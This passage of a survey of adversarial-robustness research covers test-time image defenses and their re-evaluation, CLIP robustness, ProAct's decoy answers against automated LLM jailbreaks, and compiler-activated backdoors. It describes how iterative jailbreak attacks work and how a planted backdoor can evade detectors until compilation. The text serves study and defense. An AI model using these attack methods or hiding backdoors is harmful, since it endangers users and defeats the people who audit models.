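| Static model, attacked directly | 59.4% |
| With repair, attacks transferred from the static model | 63.9% |
| With repair, attacked directly using BPDA and EoT | 58.4% |

The repair helped only against an attacker who didn't know about it, and it took 407 times as much computation as the static model. Croce and colleagues concluded that the repair weakens the network, though a one-point difference is weak evidence of harm. When they fixed the random choices, accuracy fell further, to 56.4%, so some of the remaining resistance came from randomness.

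They cut the batch from the original 512 images to 50 so that the test would fit on one graphics processor. The released code takes its comparison images from the batch under repair, so a smaller batch provides fewer of them, which may weaken the defense. But accuracy under transferred attacks was nearly the same as in the original paper, which suggests that the smaller batch did little damage.

Another concern is that the attacker could alter the whole batch, including the comparison images, so Croce and colleagues wrote a version that kept those images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the repair did not improve on the static model, even against transferred attacks.

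Many such defenses had this problem. Five of the nine used a static model that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. A method by Shi, Holtz and Mishne, which also repairs images by lowering a self-supervised loss, fell from a published robust accuracy of 51.02% to 3.7%. Croce and colleagues recommended that an adaptive attack always be at least as strong as an ordinary one, and named the 2021 paper as a case where the adaptive attack was weaker.

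### Restoring equivariance

Mao, Zhang and colleagues, again including Yang and Vondrick, took this criticism into account in the next version of the defense. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023) replaced the contrastive loss and tested the new repair against BPDA.

Equivariance means that transforming an image transforms the network's output in the same way. If a network labels every pixel of a street photograph, then mirroring the photograph should mirror the labels, and mirroring the labels back should give the original result. For a transformation *g* and a network's features *F*, the condition is

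$$F(x) = g^{-1}\big(F(g(x))\big)$$

The repair measures how similar the two sides are for eight transformations: four changes of size, two small rotations, a mirror image and a change of color. It alters the image over 20 steps to increase the total similarity. It adds random noise to the steps and gradually reduces the noise to zero.

This measure needs no extra trained network, and it checks every position in the feature map. A map of 100 by 100 positions gives 10,000 conditions, whereas the contrastive loss compares whole images. Mao and colleagues extended their earlier theorem to show that more conditions further raise the upper bound on accuracy, but a higher bound does not guarantee higher accuracy.

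For ImageNet, they used an adversarially trained network and a budget of 4/255:

| Method | Clean images | PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test-time defense | 51.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Random noise | 49.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Contrastive repair | 49.2% | 29.3% | 28.8% |
| Equivariance repair | 49.3% | 32.2% | 30.4% |

Under BPDA, the equivariance repair raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.2. Adding random noise alone raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points with about the same loss on clean images, so the repair itself accounts for about 2.4 points of the gain. Mao and colleagues tested on a random 2% of the data. If they drew it from the usual 50,000 validation images, they used about 1,000 images, and each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The repair's advantage over noise is therefore somewhat uncertain.

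The contrastive repair also remained more accurate than the undefended network here. Mao and colleagues used a batch of 400 and argued that the re-evaluation's batch of 50 had weakened the defense. Batch size may partly explain the difference in results, but the dataset, network and attack also differed. Mao and colleagues describe using BPDA with the identity function as the replacement, and do not mention averaging over the repair's randomness, as Croce and colleagues had done.

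The equivariance measurements raise another doubt about the repair on ImageNet. On Cityscapes, attacks lowered the average equivariance score from 0.694 to 0.448, and the repair raised it to 0.713. On ImageNet, attacks barely changed the score, from 0.539 to 0.538, and the repair raised it to 0.581. The repair may still have helped on ImageNet, but not by undoing damage to equivariance, since there was almost none.

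For segmentation, the results depended heavily on the network. With an adversarially trained network on Cityscapes, the repair raised the score under BPDA from 26.61 to 29.83 mIoU and lowered the clean score from 53.23 to 48.74. With an ordinary network, it raised the score under PGD from 1.31 to 30.76, but BPDA, which takes the repair into account, brought that down to 11.64. The repair also lowered the ordinary network's clean score from 58.29 to 37.95.

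Making the repair smaller reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel, the adversarially trained Cityscapes network lost no accuracy on these images but gained only about 0.4 points under BPDA.

The repair is also slow. On one segmentation task it increased the time per image from 0.016 to 1.65 seconds and memory use from 0.4 to 10.4 GB. Mao and colleagues suggested repairing only images with a low equivariance score. This raised the clean score of the ordinary Cityscapes network from 37.95 to 51.13. They gave no robust scores for this version, and an attacker could try to keep the equivariance score high enough to avoid the repair. On ImageNet, where the average scores are almost identical, the check would probably not work.

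### Test-time defenses in 2026

BPDA was the strongest attack in the equivariance paper, but testing with it can greatly overestimate a defense's robustness. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared it with attacks that use the exact gradient. They tested purifiers, which try to remove an attack by adding noise to the image and then removing the noise with a generative model. On CIFAR-10, one purifier based on a diffusion model kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA with EoT and 41.76% under the exact gradient. For a purifier based on another type of generative model, the figures were 49.80% and 6.08%.

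Researchers had often avoided exact gradients because storing every step of a long purification takes too much memory. Du and colleagues saved only the intermediate images and recomputed each step when needed, which kept memory use constant and roughly doubled the running time. An exact-gradient attack on the equivariance repair, which has only 20 steps, would be a more demanding test than BPDA. The drop in accuracy might be smaller than for the purifiers, since the ImageNet network has some robustness of its own. Until someone runs that attack, 30.4% is best read as an upper estimate.

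Even an attack that appears to use the exact gradient can leave out part of it. Each step of a repair like Mao's follows a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through the step needs second derivatives. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, leaves these out by default. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a test-time defense. CLIPure's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 91.1%, but its accuracy was 0.0% with the missing derivatives restored.

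Wesego and Rooshenas proposed a test-time defense that repairs images using a diffusion model at several noise levels. Its basic version scored 88.27% under an attack that used approximate gradients. It scored 71.09% under a fuller attack through every repair step, which they ran on only 128 images. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial noise scored 87.50% under the fuller attack. That score would be far better than any defense's in the 2022 re-evaluation, but the sample is small, and Wesego and Rooshenas ran the attack themselves. Published figures for earlier defenses looked almost as good before other researchers tested them.

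Adversarial training has a more dependable record. RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, excludes models that optimize at test time. Its CIFAR-10 list for a budget of 8/255 contains 98 networks, the newest from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first and a smaller 2023 network by Zekai Wang and colleagues ranks fifth. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the 2023 network's robust accuracy as 70.69%, so the best static networks now correctly classify more than 70% of images under attack. That is at least ten points above the network that Mao and colleagues tried to improve in 2021, and it requires no repair at test time.

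## From image classifiers to large pretrained models, 2022 to 2026

Adversarial training usually prepares a classifier for one fixed set of categories. By 2022, developers were often using large pretrained models instead, which can sort images into categories they were not specifically trained on. In *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2023), Mao, Geng and colleagues, again including Yang and Vondrick, looked for a way to make such a model robust while keeping this ability.

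### Adversarial training for CLIP

They worked with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a phrase. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned images from the web, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists. To sort photographs into new categories, a user writes a phrase for each one, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase that best matches the image. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labeled examples of the categories. The probability of phrase *t<sub>j</sub>* for image *x* is

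$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

where *f* is the image encoder, *g* is the text encoder and τ is about 0.01. Because τ is so small, slight differences in similarity decide the label. If the similarities for "dog" and "cat" are 0.28 and 0.25, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of about 95%. If an attack changes them to 0.26 and 0.27, "cat" gets 73%.

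Training CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from ImageNet is the obvious defense, but the resulting robustness does not carry over to new tasks. Ordinary adversarial training treats each class as an arbitrary number, so a dog is as different from a wolf as from a volcano. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, attributed the poor transfer to the fact that nothing in this training keeps the image encoder's output aligned with the text encoder, which CLIP needs for any category outside ImageNet.

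Mao, Geng and colleagues kept the text in the training. For each ImageNet photograph, a two-step PGD attack looks for a change δ of at most 1/255 per pixel that weakens the match with the phrase for the true class *y*. Training then adjusts the image encoder to lower

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

This is the usual classification loss, except that the probabilities come from comparing the image with phrases. The text encoder does not change, so an image encoder that learns to keep attacked images of dogs close to "a photo of a dog" should also keep them close to related phrases that another dataset might use. Later papers call the method TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training.

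The researchers published average accuracy over ImageNet and 15 other datasets on the project's code page, *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023):

| Version of CLIP | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA, learned visual prompt | 53.00% | 32.00% |
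| TeCoA, fine-tuned image encoder | 55.97% | 38.18% |

Ordinary adversarial training mainly damaged CLIP's ability to recognize new categories. After this training, CLIP classified few clean images correctly, although more than half of those classifications stayed correct under attack, compared with about a tenth for undefended CLIP. TeCoA with fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by almost 32 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 9.

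Visual prompting keeps CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a set of extra input values that are the same for every image. It worked better than fine-tuning when the training loss did not use text, and worse when it did.

### How TeCoA compares in 2026

Most later methods for making CLIP robust build on TeCoA, and most now do better. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared seven methods on a slightly different set of 16 datasets. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, TeCoA had the lowest accuracy both on clean images (49.20%) and under attack (26.33%). Their own method had the highest, at 59.60% and 35.09%. With TeCoA's original budget of 1/255, they measured its accuracy under attack at 38.43%, almost exactly the figure from 2023 and slightly above one of the newer methods.

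TeCoA's results varied widely between datasets. In the 2/255 test, it lowered clean accuracy only from 97.28% to 90.22% on STL10, a set of images of common animals and vehicles. Clean accuracy fell from 83.51% to 41.83% on Food101, which has 101 kinds of dishes, and from 58.62% to 25.28% on a dataset of car models. Robust accuracy was 69.15% on STL10 but only 6.06% on the car models and 2.10% on aircraft models. Robustness thus carried over well to broad categories like those in ImageNet but very little to fine distinctions.

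TeCoA did better when *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tested it with AutoAttack. It averaged 37.62% over 15 datasets, slightly above the later method FARE (37.18%) and about six points below the best method. Undefended CLIP scored 2.69%. TeCoA therefore keeps most of its advantage under AutoAttack, unlike the test-time repairs of 2021.

Several researchers attribute TeCoA's weakness to the text it uses. The method uses one short phrase per class, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reported that it overfits to these phrases and neglects the rest of what an image shows. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the standard phrase to attack images of six kinds of animals. Every attack lowered the similarity with that phrase, but only 64.8% lowered the similarity with more detailed descriptions of the same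 animals. Training on such attacks prepares the encoder for only a narrow range of attacks, so Zhang and colleagues attacked and trained with many descriptions per class. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped the class labels and trained on a million captioned images from the web, as CLIP's original training did on a larger scale.

Mao and Yang warned that CLIP could become a single point of failure, because models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, use its image encoder. An attack that fools the encoder can also fool these models.

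### Test-time adaptation and deepfake audio

The group also continued to work on test-time defenses, though not always against attackers. *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception* (2023), by Yun-Yun Tsai, Mao and Yang, addresses ordinary changes in the data, such as blur, noise and bad weather. Its method learns a small filter for the incoming images by lowering a self-supervised loss. The filter has far fewer parameters than a change to every pixel, so it is less likely to overfit. Blur and snow do not adapt to the defense, so the criticism of the earlier repairs matters less here.

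*Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), by Noah McDermott, Yang and Mao, presents a defense against deliberate attacks. An attacker can often make a text classifier give the wrong label by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. The defense hides words in the incoming sentence and replaces them with a language model's predictions to try to undo the attacker's changes. It needs no retraining, but an attacker who can run the same replacement step could look for wording that survives it.

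In *I Can Hear You* (2025), Yang, Mao and others returned to adversarial training, this time to detect deepfake audio. They found that good detectors often relied on high frequencies that people barely notice, which an attacker can alter without making a voice sound different, so they concentrated the training attacks on those frequencies. They also tested robustness to ordinary distortions of the recordings.

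### Decoy answers against automated jailbreaks

With chatbots, the attacker usually wants a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. The attacker may write anything, so there is no perturbation budget. In automated attacks, a second language model writes a prompt, judges the reply and tries again until it judges the attack successful.

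Refusals can help such an attack by revealing which prompts fail. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), Zhao, Peng and colleagues, with Yang as last author, looked at attacks that eventually got past an input filter. Of these, 12% had succeeded on the first attempt, 36% by the third, and all by the fifth. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from what the attacker learned from refusals and how much came from having more attempts.

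Their defense, ProAct, gives the attacker a false success instead. It has three steps:

- A language model checks whether the chatbot has refused a request. If it has not, ProAct leaves the answer alone.
- After a refusal, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy. A typical decoy is a meaningless string of symbols with a note presenting it as encoded instructions.
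- A third model judges whether the decoy looks harmful and relevant. If not, its reasons go back to the second model, which tries again until the decoy passes or the attempts run out.

For a reply *r*, the aim is to maximize

$$S_{\text{attacker}}(r)\,\big(1 - S_{\text{true}}(r)\big)$$

Each score is 1 if the reply counts as harmful and 0 if not. The product is 1 only when the attacker's judge scores a harmless reply as harmful. ProAct has no access to the attacker's judge, so it uses its own judge as a substitute.

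Zhao and colleagues tested four automated attacks on six language models with four sets of harmful requests, for a total of 96 combinations. One of the attacks came from the group's paper *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2025), which presented an automated tool for exposing safety failures. ProAct's largest reduction in attack success rate, from 94% to 0%, is the source of the paper's headline figure. The average reduction was about 43 percentage points. With ProAct, the success rate was below 5% in 48 combinations, but 18 of those were already below 5% without it. ProAct was least reliable against X-Teaming, an attack that spreads its requests over a conversation. On one set of requests, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell only from 79% to 69%.

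The researchers also added ProAct to three existing defenses on GPT-4.1-mini, using the two strongest attacks. Averaged over the four sets of requests, the attacks succeeded this often:

| Existing defense | Alone | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 32.5% |
| Reminder to act responsibly | 56.5% | 22.1% |
| Filter on requests | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| Filter on answers | 30.4% | 18.8% |

Used alone, the filter on answers did slightly better than ProAct, but it added about 3,750 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to an ordinary request, compared with about 380 for ProAct. Together they cut X-Teaming's success rate to between 0% and 2%, but the other attack still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

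These success rates come from the attack tools' own reports. A tool that accepts a decoy would report it as a success, so someone must have separated decoys from harmful answers before counting, and the paper does not explain how.

More seriously, Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the decoys. In the closest experiment, a separate judge model scored 100 decoys from 1 to 5 on how fully each complied with the harmful request. The average was 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 4.52 with GPT-5. GPT-5, the stronger model, was almost as easy to deceive, but neither model had been told to expect deception. An informed attacker could try to decode the supposed instructions or keep searching after an apparent success. The image repairs of 2021 also looked effective until Croce and colleagues attacked them with full knowledge of the defense.

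ProAct did not change the scores of two models on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions such as word limits. This is weak evidence that ordinary users lose nothing, because such instructions rarely lead to refusals. The people most at risk are those whose legitimate requests the chatbot would wrongly refuse, because they would instead receive a convincing but meaningless answer, which may be worse than an open refusal.

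### A backdoor that appears during compilation

Yang combined his work on systems and on model security in a study of deep-learning compilers, which convert a trained network into faster code for a particular processor. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked whether an official, unmodified compiler could activate a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

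Compilers save time by merging and reordering calculations. The result is mathematically the same, but computers round at each step, so the order can change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Chen and colleagues compared three networks with their compiled versions on 100 random test inputs each. The outputs always differed, but by less than about one part in a million, and the predicted labels always matched.

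An attacker can build a network that magnifies these differences. Chen and colleagues did this with six networks, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. Afterward, the trigger worked every time, while the labels for ordinary inputs stayed the same. Inspecting a network before compilation, or comparing the two versions on ordinary inputs, is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor.

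They also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and in 31 of them found triggers that nobody appears to have planted. These triggers show that compilation can change a popular model's answers, but they are less alarming than a planted backdoor because they would give an attacker much less control. The search began with inputs for which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so even a tiny rounding difference could change the label.

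### Yang's current emphasis

An older version of Yang's home page, which lists courses up to fall 2025, includes the multitask paper among its selected publications and lists the security and robustness of machine learning as the first of three research areas. The multitask paper is not among the six selected papers on his late-2026 page at Columbia University. DeepXplore appears on both pages. The newer selection also includes Raidar, a method that detects AI-generated text by asking a language model to rewrite it and measuring how little changes, and a 2015 paper on machine unlearning, the removal of chosen training data's influence from a model.

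Of the 12 recent papers on the newer page, five are about AI agents or models that write and repair code. One of these agents fixed 54.5% of a set of Linux kernel crashes without being told where the fault was. Another four papers are about finding flaws in software such as web applications and cryptographic programs. The remaining three are ProAct, the compiler study and Radshield, which protects computers in space from errors caused by radiation and has run on NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. None of the 12 is about small changes to images.
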